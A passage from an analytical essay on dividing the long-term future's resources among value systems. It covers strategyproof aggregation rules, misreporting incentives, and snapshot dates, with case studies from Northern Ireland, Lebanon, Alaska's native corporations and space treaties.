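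Mistakes happen in the other direction too. Pew Research Center counts people as Jews or Christians if they describe themselves that way, but it acknowledges that some of them might count as atheists or agnostics if it classified them by their beliefs about God.

### How far philosophers differ from the public

Religious views might get a much smaller share if shares followed specialists' credences than if they followed a headcount. About 76% of the world's people identify with a religion, but in a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 18.9% of those who answered the question about God accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism.

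The difference between religious affiliation and theism seems unlikely to explain a gap of 57 percentage points, even though some religious people don't believe in God and many unaffiliated people do.

The philosophers' answers aren't credences either. Someone who leans slightly towards atheism counts the same as someone who is certain of it. Suppose the theists had 90% credence in theism on average, the atheists 10% and the others 50%. The average would be

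$$0.189 \times 0.9 + 0.669 \times 0.1 + 0.140 \times 0.5 \approx 31\%$$

Theism's share would then be more than one and a half times what a headcount of theists would give it, but still far below the public's rate of religious affiliation.

Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey. Correcting for the gender and specialism of those who replied moved the figure for theism by less than half a percentage point. But the survey left out philosophers who don't publish in English, so the correction can't account for their views. About four fifths of the target group worked in six mainly English-speaking countries. The organisers also didn't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth.

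The survey's question about ethics is more closely related to values. Virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, had 37.0% support; deontology, which focuses on duties, had 32.1%; consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, had 30.6%; and other answers had 18.2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could support several theories. Counting only philosophers who supported a single theory gives virtue ethics 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4% and deontology 19.7%, so consequentialism moves from third place to second.

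None of these labels determines what to do with a galaxy. Consequentialists include total utilitarians, but also people who would judge results by how much beauty or knowledge they contain.

### Which differences would survive better data?

Muslims and Hindus would almost certainly still get less from a division by holdings than from a headcount. The estimate of Muslims' wealth would have to be too low by a factor of more than four for them to get the same share either way. Economic growth since 2010 may have narrowed the gap, but Grim and Connor's projections for 2020 imply that Muslims would have only about 17% of world income and Hindus about 7%. The size of their loss is much less certain, and a good survey of wealth by religion could change the figures considerably.

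"Everyone else" makes up 30.5% of people and holds 34.8% of wealth, but the wealth estimate is too rough for a difference this small to be reliable.

Equal shares depend on how people are divided into groups, which better data wouldn't settle. With five groups, Jews and "everyone else" would each get 20% of the universe. Splitting "everyone else" into three would make seven groups, lowering the Jewish share to 14.3% and raising the combined share of "everyone else" to 42.9%. A headcount would give Jews 0.2%. The unaffiliated might not belong on the list, since they share no doctrine, and someone could just as well list atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular" separately.

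Religion may also be the wrong way to divide people, since members of the same faith can want opposite things from the future. If just one person in a thousand had a linear view, the choice of basis would matter most to those 8 million people. Nobody knows how many of them belong to each religion, what they own or what they want.

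## Can people gain by misreporting their convictions?

A worldwide survey could ask people what they want done with distant galaxies, but if the answers determined the shares, many people would have a reason to answer falsely. A woman with 60% credence in a religious ethic could report 90%. If she later lost her faith, she could conceal her doubts and let officials go on counting her as a believer. She could also declare a view she has never held. Or she could actually change her convictions because she would gain by it, joining a congregation and avoiding books that might unsettle her, and then everything she told the officials would be true.

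If shares follow credences, every percentage point counts, so people gain by exaggerating their certainty and hiding their doubts. A headcount that considers only each person's strongest view removes most of this temptation, because 51% credence counts as much as 100%. But someone whose faith has slipped to 49% then has a strong reason to hide it, and recruiters could pay people to declare a view or convert to it. Equal shares reward false declarations most of all. If there are fifty views and three friends pretend to hold a fifty-first, the new view gets about 392 million galaxies. (Splitting a real view into sects has a similar effect without anyone lying.)

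When shares depend on bargaining power, people gain by pretending to mind a breakdown in talks less than they do. In the case of the two musicians, the pianist would get 35% of the evenings because he hates the noise when both play. If he convinced everyone that he minded it no more than the trumpeter does, he would get 50%. People have the least reason to misreport their convictions when shares depend on holdings, since owners spend what they have and nobody needs to ask what they believe.

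### Averages and medians

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want or believe. Averaging fails this test whenever people want the resources divided between views. Suppose three people want view A to get 60%, 60% and 30% of the galaxies, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own figure. The average of honest reports is 50%. If the first person reports 90% instead, the average becomes

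$$\frac{90 + 60 + 30}{3} = 60\%$$

which is exactly what she wants. The third person can respond by reporting 0%, which brings the average back to 50%, and the second can then report 90%, which returns it to 60%. At that point nobody can do better by changing their report, and nobody is reporting honestly.

The median, or middle report, is also 60%, and no one loses by reporting honestly. The first two people already have what they want, and the median will stay at 60% whatever the third reports. In general, someone who wants a figure below the median can change the median only by reporting a figure above it, which moves the result further from what she wants.

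The median's drawback is that it can ignore a large minority. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a hundred people want everything to go to one alternative and ninety-nine want it all to go to another. The average gives the first alternative about 50%, while the median gives it 100%. Freeman and colleagues want a rule to be *proportional*, meaning that when each person wants everything to go to a single alternative, each alternative's share equals the fraction of people who support it.

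With only two views, a rule can be both strategyproof and proportional. Officials add imaginary reports, called phantoms, and take the median of all the reports, real and imaginary. For $n$ people there are $n+1$ phantoms, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. With three people they are at 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%. If two people want everything for A and one wants everything for B, the median of the seven numbers is 66.7%, so A gets two thirds, as proportionality requires. Freeman and colleagues show that this is the only rule for two alternatives that is strategyproof and proportional, treats all people alike, and never has its result jump after a small change in the reports.

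This rule is still a poor substitute for averaging people's credences. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people have 70% credence in A and the other 40 are certain of B, so A's average credence is 42%. If everyone wants the galaxies divided according to their own credences, the phantom rule gives A 60%, the same as a headcount of the people who favour it. Averaging would also give A 60% once people started to lie, because all 60 of A's supporters would report 100%. So even a rule that gives people no reason to lie ignores the doubts that were supposed to distinguish credences from a headcount.

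### Three or more views

Officials can't simply take a separate median for each of several views, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If three people each want everything for a different view, every median is 0%. Freeman and colleagues solve this with *moving phantoms*. All the phantoms start at 0% and rise until the medians add up to 100%. In one version, which they call independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise.

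Their example has three people and three alternatives, and the phantoms stop at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%:

| | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person wants | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Second person wants | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Third person wants | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Moving phantoms give | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Averaging would give | 46.7% | 33.3% | 20% |

Lying fails under these rules for a reason similar to why it fails under the ordinary median. If the phantoms stayed where they were, a false report could only push the medians away from what the liar wants. The phantoms then have to move to make the total 100% again, which may bring the result back towards her ideal, but never by more than her lie pushed it away.

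The proof assumes that people judge a division by adding up how far each view's share is from the one they want. For the first person in the table, the result is $40 + 10 + 30 = 80$ points from her ideal. This measure fits her only if she minds a misplaced galaxy equally whichever view gets it. Someone who thinks B's plans are harmless and C's are monstrous doesn't judge divisions this way, so the proof doesn't rule out that she could gain by lying.

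The independent markets rule can also waste resources. Suppose one person wants 80% for A and 20% for B, while another wants 80% for A and 20% for C. The rule gives A only 60% and B and C 20% each, although both people would prefer 80% for A and 10% each for B and C. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one moving-phantom rule always avoids such waste, at least when there are as many alternatives as the square of the number of voters. That rule, which gives everything to the hundred and nothing to the ninety-nine, picks the division with the smallest total distance from what everyone wants.

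They didn't know whether better strategyproof rules existed outside the moving-phantom family. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategyproof rules outside it, but these don't help with fairness, because the known limits on how close moving-phantom rules can come to a fair division in the worst case apply to every strategyproof rule that is continuous and treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.

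Asking simpler questions doesn't remove the conflict either. In the model of Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, each person only says which projects she approves of, and she cares only about the total fraction of resources that goes to them. Three properties seem reasonable to require:

- The rule is efficient, so no other division would give someone more without giving someone else less.
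- It is strategyproof.
- Everyone sees a positive amount go to at least one project she approves of.

In a talk on the same work, Brandt says that no rule has all three properties when there are at least four projects and six people. The last property is very weak, since a billionth of a galaxy would satisfy it.

A rule can have any two of the properties. Giving everything to the most widely approved view is efficient and strategyproof, but it can leave a minority with nothing. Another rule gives each person's portion to the most widely approved view among those she approves of. It is strategyproof and protects minorities, but it sometimes wastes resources. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) show in *Fair mixing* that the waste is small when few people take part, but that offers little reassurance for a division among eight billion people.

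The remaining option is to maximise the product of everyone's results, as in Nash bargaining. This is efficient and protects minorities, but people can gain by hiding some of their convictions. Suppose one person approves of A and B, a second only of A, a third of B and C, and a fourth only of C. The rule gives A and C half each, so the first person gets 50%. If she pretends to approve only of B, the rule gives A 25% and B and C 37.5% each. She actually approves of both A and B, so she gets 62.5%. Under this rule, nobody can more than double her result by lying.

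### Directing one's own portion

If each person directs her own two and a half galaxies, nobody has to report anything. A person who cares only about what happens in her own galaxies does best by using them as she really wants, so giving people portions avoids the impossibility results for people like her.

But people may also care about how the universe as a whole is divided, which gives them a reason to offset one another's choices. Suppose the three people from earlier, who want A to get 60%, 60% and 30% of everything, each receive a third of the galaxies. The first expects the others to follow their own figures, so she devotes 90% of her portion to A to bring the total to 60%. If the second does the same without knowing about her plan, A gets 70%, which is more than any of them wanted. Nobody has lied, but an observer couldn't work out their convictions from their choices.

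Offsetting causes less trouble if people can see one another's choices and revise their own. Freeman and colleagues describe a game in which each person can spend up to one credit on each alternative, and each alternative's share is proportional to the credits spent on it. Once nobody wants to change their spending, the division is the same as under the independent markets rule.

A coordinator could also do the offsetting for people. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule for donors who want their causes funded in certain proportions and judge the result by whichever cause falls furthest short. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 galaxies each. Ann wants equal amounts for causes A and B, and Bob cares only about B. The rule uses all of Ann's galaxies for A and all of Bob's for B, so Ann can tell the truth and still get the balance she wants. Under this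 rule, no group can gain by misreporting its wishes or contributing less. According to *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024), no group of donors would want to redirect its contributions afterwards.

The guarantee depends on people wanting a balance. It holds for someone who thinks the universe needs both wilderness and cities, but not for someone who would be equally happy with either and just wants as many galaxies as possible to go to one or the other. She could claim to like only wilderness and leave the cities to other people, like the person who hid her approval of A.

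### Paying people to be honest

Weather forecasters can earn more by being honest because it eventually rains or doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $p$ but reports $r$. She loses $(1-r)^2$ points if it rains and $r^2$ if it stays dry, so she expects to lose

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $2(r-p)$, so her expected loss is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes, $r = p$.

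This kind of scoring rule can't work for credences in moral theories, because no later event shows which theory was true. Officials could score people against the verdict of a future panel of philosophers, but people would try to predict the panel's verdict instead of reporting their own convictions. A Catholic who expected the panel to be secular would have to report a low credence in Catholicism to score well.

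Dražen Prelec, who studies decision-making at MIT, proposed a way around this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question about herself and also predicts how everyone else will answer. If $x_k$ is the fraction who give answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the typical prediction of that fraction (a geometric mean), then anyone who gives answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

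plus a further score for the accuracy of her own prediction. An answer earns more if it is more common than people expected. For example, if 30% of people say they hold view A and the typical prediction was 20%, each of them receives $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If the other 70% gave an answer with a typical prediction of 78%, each of them loses about 0.11.

People tend to treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Someone who holds A will therefore usually think it more common than others do, and expect the typical prediction for A to be too low. This makes answering truthfully her best strategy, as long as other people are honest too. Prelec's proof also requires many respondents who start from the same background assumptions and differ only in what their own opinions tell them about the population.

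The last condition is the most doubtful for a division of the universe. Anyone can look up how many Hindus there are, so a Hindu learns almost nothing about the total from her own faith and has no reason to think that others have underestimated it. The serum would work better for questions without published figures, such as whether people have linear views. Even then, a large church could tell its members to give the same false answer and make matching predictions. The payments would also have to outweigh what people gain by lying, and no ordinary sum of money would do that for someone with a linear view whose lie could redirect two and a half galaxies.

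### Unionists for a vote, Jedi for a joke

In 2001, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly changed their official identities to alter the result of a vote. Each member had registered as a nationalist, a unionist or "other", and electing a First Minister required a majority of nationalists and a majority of unionists. 4NI's *Trimble fails in bid for re-election as First Minister* (2001) reports that on 2 November David Trimble lost because he won only 49.2% of unionist votes, despite winning 70% of all votes.

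The Assembly's rules against tactical switching required a member to give 30 days' notice and keep the new identity until the next election. In the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) debate that morning, Jane Morrice of the Women's Coalition, a small cross-community party, asked members to let changes take effect immediately. She said openly that nobody had persuaded her and her colleague to change their identities. They wanted to save the power-sharing government. David Ford, who led the non-sectarian Alliance Party, refused to join in and objected to a system in which his members' votes counted for less. Cadwallader reports in the Irish Echo that Alliance gave in the following night in return for a promised review of the voting rules.

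According to the minutes of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) for 6 November, members voted 70 to 29 to allow immediate changes, with 28 of 57 unionists (49.1%) in favour. The Speaker then opened letters in which Ford and two colleagues declared themselves unionists. The same 70 members then voted for Trimble and the same 29 against, but 31 of 60 unionists (51.7%) were now in favour, and he won.

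The three deceived nobody, and they may well have done a good thing. The Irish Times later quoted Ford as saying that they had "saved" the institutions and would not do it again. But a safeguard for unionists failed to stop something that most of the members originally registered as unionists opposed. Electing Trimble required the support of a majority of unionists, while changing the rule that protected this requirement took only 40% of them. Parliament has since tied changes of identity to changes of party membership. In a division of the universe, the rules about switching would need to be at least as hard to change as the shares.

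The stakes were much lower in the 2001 census of England and Wales, when 390,127 people gave their religion as Jedi, after the knights in the *Star Wars* films. More people gave this answer than Jewish, Buddhist or Sikh, according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times. An internet campaign had urged people to do it because they loved the films or "just to annoy people", and a chain email falsely claimed that enough answers would win Jedi official recognition. By 2011 the number had fallen to 176,632, according to the census director in LBC's *ONS director talks Jedi, war and football in census Q&A on Reddit*.

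Under a headcount, the Jedi of 2001 would have received nearly a million galaxies. If officials had added Jedi to a list of fifty views with equal shares, it would have received about 392 million. Real stakes might deter some people who answer as a joke, but they would attract people who lie for gain.

Officials avoided the problem by overruling the answers. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, the ONS, the UK's national statistics office, counted people who answered "Jedi Knight", "Heavy Metal", "Football" or "Climate Concerned" as having no religion, as it explained in reply to a request for information. That is reasonable for a question about religion, but concern about the climate could easily be part of someone's value system, and a few people practise Jediism sincerely. Anyone dividing the long-term future among value systems would have to separate sincere answers from jokes, and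 the two look the same on the form.

### Checking whether people mean it

One way to discourage false declarations is to bind people to the views they declare. If anyone who declares herself a Buddhist must leave her galaxies to Buddhist trustees, she gains little by pretending. This works well against people who lie for private gain, but a person could still declare her second-favourite view because she expects others to support her favourite.

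Officials could also ask people to make a sacrifice for their cause, such as giving it a tenth of their income for ten years. A sacrifice separates honest people from liars only if liars find it harder to make. Giving up meat is a good test of concern for animals, because people who care about animals mind it less. Money is a poor test, because rich liars can easily pay and honest people who are poor may not be able to. But someone who secretly holds a linear view, and expects to gain whole galaxies for it by lying, would accept almost any diet.

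Past conduct is harder to fake than stated convictions. If a man gave to his church for thirty years before anyone proposed dividing the universe, he can't have done it to win a share of it. But relying on such records would favour people with money and long memberships over recent converts and people who had to hide their faith. The records would also be very weak evidence of people's views on distant galaxies, because a total utilitarian and a person with ordinary charitable instincts might have bought the same malaria nets all their lives.

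An advanced AI system might be better at detecting lies. It could interview each person for weeks, ask about unfamiliar cases, and compare their answers with how they have lived. It might also be able to inspect a digital mind directly. But at this scale, even small error rates would lead to many false accusations. Suppose 1% of 8 billion people lie, and the system catches 95% of them but wrongly accuses 2% of honest people. It would accuse 76 million liars and about 158 million honest people, so about two out of three accusations would be false. People would also have to trust whoever built the system, and a secular company would have a hard time convincing believers that its system had judged their faith fairly.

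Privacy is a more basic objection. People have a strong interest in keeping their doubts to themselves, and in some countries leaving the official religion is a crime. A record of what eight billion people really believe would help a government persecute dissenters. The system could reduce this danger by running on a device that the person controls, reporting only how to divide her portion and then deleting the interview. She might still worry that someone had tampered with the system. Making the interview voluntary wouldn't help much if people who refused got less, and neighbours might take a refusal as a sign that someone had something to hide.

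This intrusion seems hard to justify if people direct their own portions, because they would then gain so little by lying. It would be more useful if shares follow credences, but it would also be most invasive in that case, because the officials would need to know exactly how much doubt each person has.

Even a perfect examiner would pass someone who adopted a conviction for gain and came to hold it sincerely. Suppose a sect offers a poor family a house if they join. They attend services to keep the house, make friends there, and after ten years believe every word. Their children have never believed anything else. Treating them as liars would be unfair, and many people come to sincere beliefs through marriage or friendship. But the sect would still have gained two and a half galaxies per family member for the price of a house. Counting people's convictions as they stood before anyone made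 such offers would remove the sect's reason to make them.

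## On what date should shares be fixed?

Shares might depend on adherents, credences, power or holdings, all of which change over time. Officials therefore have to choose a *snapshot date*, the date whose facts determine the shares. If they count convictions as of a date before a sect first offers free houses to converts, the offer won't increase the sect's share.

Suppose the adherents of one view make up 1% of the population, and their number grows by 3% a year while the rest of the population stays the same size. After $t$ years, a headcount would give the view a share of

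$$s(t) = \frac{1.03^t}{1.03^t + 99}$$

| Years until the snapshot | View's share | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 200 million |
| 50 | 4.2% | 850 million |
| 100 | 16% | 3.3 billion |
| 155 | 50% | 10 billion |
| 200 | 79% | 16 billion |

Around the hundredth year, each further year of delay would give the view about 80 million more galaxies, so its adherents would want to wait and everyone else to settle early.

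If shares were fixed as of a past date, such as 2020, nobody could enlarge their view's share by recruiting adherents, building weapons or getting rich before the division. But the shares would not reflect whatever people have learned since then or the convictions of anyone born later. Announcing a future date would give people time to learn and would include more of them, but it would also give them time to compete for adherents, power or wealth, whichever determined the shares.

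### A date already past

If people had divided the universe in 1700, utilitarianism would have got nothing, because Jeremy Bentham didn't set it out until 1789. Hardly anyone in 1700 was campaigning to abolish slavery. A date five or ten years ago would do much less damage, unless the next few decades bring moral ideas as important as those.

People could still manipulate the result by lying about their past beliefs. Censuses show how many people called themselves Hindu in a given year, but no records show who held a linear view. Officials would have to ask people what they used to believe, and the answers would be no more reliable than answers about what they believe now.

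Negotiators could also argue for whichever past date suited them. By Pew Research Center's figures, people with no religion would get about 180 million more galaxies if shares were fixed as of 2020 rather than 2010. Governments argue in a similar way over the reference years for fishing quotas.

An early date is also hard on later generations. If the growing view's share stayed at 1%, each of its members a century later would have about a nineteenth as much as each non-member. That may be fair to parents who chose to have large families, but their children had no say in that decision.

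### Today

Fixing shares as of today would count more people and more recent ideas than using a past date. If the announcement came as a surprise, nobody could prepare for it, which is why finance ministers often apply a tax change from the moment they announce it. But a worldwide agreement would probably take years to negotiate. The parties would then have to either keep the date of the first announcement, which would by then be in the past, or choose a later one and give everyone time to compete for larger shares.

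Today's convictions may also be a poor guide to what people would want if they had more freedom to think. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Shares fixed in 1880 would therefore reflect different Mormon convictions from shares fixed today, though the change began with government pressure rather than a better argument.

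Much of today's moral agreement may not last either. People with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more disagreement once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue what they value for its own sake. A survey today might therefore miss differences that would matter a great deal to how people use distant galaxies.

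### The moment of transition

Shares fixed at the transition would match the facts when people begin to use space on a large scale. This matters most if shares depend on power, because a party that had grown much stronger since an earlier snapshot might refuse to honour it.

But people would anticipate the date, and many of the facts that determine the shares could change quickly just before it. If investments returned a thousandfold a year, as in the scenario from Astral Codex Ten, a fortune would grow by 78% in a month. A view's number of adherents could change even faster if digital copies counted.

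The transition also takes time, so someone would have to choose a day within it. If the snapshot were taken when an AI system first passed some test, the companies building such systems could bring the day forward or delay it, and they would be tempted to do so if they owned a rapidly growing part of the world's wealth.

Averaging the facts over a long period would discourage a last-minute rush. If a view had 1% of the population for nineteen years and its supporters used bribes to raise that to 21% in the twentieth, its average would be only 2%. Supporters could still start competing for shares twenty years earlier, but they would have to keep their gains for much longer.

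### Bargaining before or after people get rich

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same bargaining rule can give very different results depending on when people use it. They consider people who badly want some things in limited amounts, such as a comfortable home, and who value everything else in proportion to how much of it they get. While these people are poor, others can satisfy most of their wants with few resources. Once they are very rich, they already have the home and want only more of everything else.

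Suppose a poor group negotiates with the holders of a linear view over the distant galaxies. The poor group values all the galaxies together at 1 and a comfortable life at $k$, and the comfortable life takes a negligible amount of resources. If talks fail, both sides get nothing. If the poor group gets the comfortable life and a fraction $x$ of the galaxies, Nash bargaining maximises

$$(k + x)(1 - x)$$

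The best value of $x$ is $(1-k)/2$, or zero if $k$ is 1 or more. So if a comfortable life is worth at least as much to the poor group as all the galaxies, its members accept the comfortable life and the other side gets every galaxy.

If the same people negotiate after they become rich, they keep their comfortable lives even if talks fail. They can gain only galaxies, so the product of their gains is $x(1-x)$, which is largest when each side gets half.

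People with linear moral views therefore have a good reason to bargain early. But they get such favourable terms only because the other group would stay poor without a deal. If AI were about to make everyone rich anyway, the poor group could refuse and wait for half the galaxies. An early deal might also depend on the poor group not realising how rich it will become, and its members could later complain that the people with linear views had taken advantage of them.

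### After long reflection

Fixing shares only after people have thought for a long time would protect against ignorance and hasty mistakes, and very few galaxies would become unreachable in the meantime.

Reflection may not bring people's views closer together, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close to each other, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. A division would still be useful, since people who disagree more have more reason to want separate shares. But a view that had a large share at the start of the reflection might have split into a thousand views by the end.

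Many people might also reject the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would either doubt that reflection could change their minds or find their more reflective selves undesirably alien. They suggest that persuading someone of what she would believe after millions of years of thought would be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

The waiting period also has dangers. Some ideas might spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true, and then be almost impossible to get rid of. Someone would also have to govern in the meantime and stop people from launching probes early. A group that seized power before the snapshot could prevent it.

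People could be counted on one date and their beliefs recorded on a later one. For example, everyone alive today could get an equal portion and have a century to decide which view to support with it. A view's adherents couldn't then increase its share by having more children or making copies of themselves, but people could still learn and change their minds. However, adherents would still compete for converts, and people born later would own only what others gave them. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly counts the people alive now, but uses what they would want if they were better informed.

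### Lebanon's six-to-five parliament

Lebanon kept a fixed division of parliamentary seats for decades while its population changed. FPRI (2016), a country study by an American research institute, lists the 1932 census as the country's last official one. That census found a narrow Christian majority. At independence in 1943, Lebanon's leaders agreed on an unwritten National Pact for sharing power among the religious communities. In every parliamentary election from then until 1972, Christians had six seats for every five held by Muslims, or 54.5% of the total.

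WorldDisk's *Parliament of Lebanon* reports that Muslims had more children than Christians and that more Christians emigrated. By the 1960s Muslims were almost certainly the majority, and they were openly dissatisfied with the ratio, but Christian politicians refused to change it. A new census would have strengthened the case for changing the ratio, but no government held one.

A civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975 and lasted about fifteen years. Carnegie Endowment (2010), a guide to the country's constitution, lists the ratio among the issues behind it. The war had other important causes, including the presence of armed Palestinian groups, so a fairer parliament might not have prevented it.

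The Taif Agreement, which Lebanese politicians signed in 1989 to end the war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament. PSA Parliaments (2024) gives the old ratio of Christians to Muslims as 55:45, which is six to five rounded to whole percentages. The last parliament elected before the war had 54 Christian seats and 45 Muslim seats. The agreement provided for 108 seats instead of 99, so Muslims gained nine and Christians lost none, although the Christian share fell from 54.5% to 50%. Parliament now has 128 seats, still split equally, and Stanford CDDRL's *Lebanon, by the Numbers* reports that 11 sects share them.

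Adding seats probably made the change easier to accept, because no Christian politician had to lose a seat. Nobody can add galaxies, so a larger share for one view would have to come from the other views' shares or from a reserve.

The new ratio wasn't based on an updated count either. The agreement gives Christians and Muslims half the seats each, whatever their numbers. The Carnegie Endowment describes Muslims as the majority, so a headcount would give them more than half. FPRI is therefore wrong to trace today's seats to the 1932 census, at least for the split between Christians and Muslims. Equal halves prevent either side from gaining seats from the other through births or emigration, but a large enough change in numbers could make this ratio look as unfair as the old one.

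### Alaska Natives born too late

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act used a much more precise date. After oil was discovered on Alaska's North Slope in the 1960s, the United States wanted to settle Native land claims so that companies could build a pipeline. Under the Act, signed on 18 December 1971, Alaska Natives gave up those claims, and new Native-owned corporations received \$962.5 million and 44 million acres. A Native person who was alive on the day of signing generally got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents also got 100 in a village corporation.

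Blair (2016), in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, explains that Congress treated the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act as a legal settlement, so only people alive at the time counted as parties to it. People born later could inherit shares or receive them as gifts, but they got none of their own. Some eligible people also missed the deadline to enrol. In 1970, 141 of Alaska's 287 village communities had no satisfactory telephone or radio link, and many Native people spoke little English or were away fighting in Vietnam.

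The *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987*, which became law on 3 February 1988, let each corporation's shareholders decide whether to issue shares to Natives born later. It also allowed new shares for people who had missed enrolment and for anyone aged 65 or over. Each person could get at most 100 of these shares, and a corporation could cancel them when the holder died. A 1992 amendment admitted descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry.

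Proposals to issue new shares had met resistance in Washington. According to a White House document in the Reagan Library, giving new stock away would dilute existing shares, and the proposed amendments were offensive as policy. The document also contains a warning that continued limits on selling stock might amount to taking people's property without compensation. Holders of galaxies could raise similar objections to any later change in their shares.

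Congress let existing shareholders, who had the most to lose from dilution, decide whether to issue shares to descendants. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) reports that only about a dozen of roughly 200 corporations had done so fifty years after the settlement. It describes Justin Mitchak Gatten, who had inherited just ten shares in his village corporation and didn't qualify for the building plots it offered to its original shareholders. He rented an ageing hut with his wife and four children.

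Older shareholders had an argument against issuing new shares besides self-interest. Gerad Godfrey told Alaska Public Media that the original shareholders of his corporation had gone without early dividends so that it could invest, and by 2021 it paid about \$20,000 a year on 100 shares. Godfrey opposed issuing new shares even though he was born in 1972, just too late to get any. If the holders of one view save their galaxies while others use theirs up, the savers could object to a new division on the same ground.

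More corporations have since opened their rolls. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) said that six of the 12 regional corporations had approved new shares for descendants. In October 2025 shareholders voted to do so at three more, Bering Straits, Bristol Bay and Chugach, which makes nine. In KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025), the corporation's president says that about 86% of the vote there was in favour. (He and the station date the change in the law to 1991, but that was when the original limits on selling stock were due to end.)

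The terms help explain the large majority. Bristol Bay began with about 5,500 shareholders with 100 shares each, and about 12,000 descendants may now qualify for 20 each. If all of them enrol and every share earns the same dividend, the original shares will receive about 70% of the money. If each descendant had been given 100 shares, the original shares would have received only 31%. The new shares also return to the corporation when the holder dies, so that it can give them to other descendants.

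Changing the eligibility rules can exclude new groups. Chugach's *Opening the Rolls* offers 50 shares each to the children of original shareholders, but grandchildren don't qualify, and the limit of 100,000 shares leaves room for only 2,000 people. Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* says that people born before the 1971 date with less than one quarter Native ancestry still can't get new shares unless Congress amends the law again. A sibling with the same ancestry born after that date could qualify.

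Some disputes about who belonged in the original settlement remain open. Alaska Native News' *Landless Bill Advances from Senate Committee* reports that in July 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to give 23,040 acres to each of five communities left out in 1971. The House had already passed a similar bill.

Shareholders in Alaska eventually voted to dilute their own shares, while Christian politicians in Lebanon refused to dilute theirs until after a war. But the newcomers in Alaska were mostly the shareholders' children and grandchildren, and many got smaller shares. People would probably be much less generous to new adherents of a rival view.

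### Several dates in turn

Dividing the galaxies in instalments would avoid staking everything on one date, and the AI 2040 scenario also uses instalments. Suppose officials hand out a fifth of the galaxies now and another fifth every 25 years, each time according to a new headcount. The view that starts with 1% and grows by 3% a year then gets

$$\frac{1.0 + 2.1 + 4.2 + 8.5 + 16.3}{5} \approx 6.4\%$$

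of the total. Its later members count for something, but its growth brings it much less than a single snapshot after a century would. A mistake in one count affects only a fifth of the galaxies, and people can correct the rules before the next.

Fixing shares in instalments would prolong the race for adherents, although each round would have lower stakes. Winners of the first round could also use their galaxies to recruit people or build weapons before the second. They would have less of an advantage if the first instalment were much smaller than the later ones.

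The parties would need to agree on the whole schedule at the start, before they knew who would gain from each new count. The United States reassigns seats in the House of Representatives after each ten-year census, but Congress failed to do so after the 1920 census, when rural states stood to lose seats. In 1929 it passed a law making the process largely automatic. An automatic rule is harder to block than one that needs a new vote each time, though a group with enough power could still ignore it.

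Taking galaxies back would be much harder than holding some in reserve. Bristol Bay can reissue a share when its holder dies, but a galaxy's owners might live for billions of years, and by then the galaxy would be full of other people with claims to it. Later instalments would therefore have to come from galaxies that nobody had settled. Someone would have to guard these for a century, and anyone strong enough to do that might seize them.

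## What do international agreements on shared resources show?

Governments have spent decades negotiating over resources that no country owned, such as Antarctica, satellite orbits and the deep seabed. Some of their agreements give each country a share, while others stop anyone from taking one.

### Agreeing not to divide

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. Twelve governments froze the dispute in 1959 by signing the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article IV, no country has to give up its claim or recognise another's, and none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building research stations, or doing anything else in Antarctica while the treaty is in force, does not strengthen a country's claim.

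The freeze has lasted more than sixty years. It suited the claimants, who kept their claims, and was easy for other countries to accept, since they could go on ignoring those claims. Minerals were harder to settle. Governments negotiated rules for mining in 1988, but the deal collapsed when Australia and France refused to join, and a 1991 protocol banned mining instead. From 2048, any country with a vote under the treaty can call a conference to review the ban. The twelve original members have permanent votes, while later members get one only if they do substantial research in Antarctica, so a country can gain political influence, but not land, by running a research station there.

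The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further by forbidding "national appropriation" of outer space through a claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means (Article II; United Nations, 2002). Article I leaves all countries free to explore and use outer space, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a research group, counts 116 parties to the treaty.

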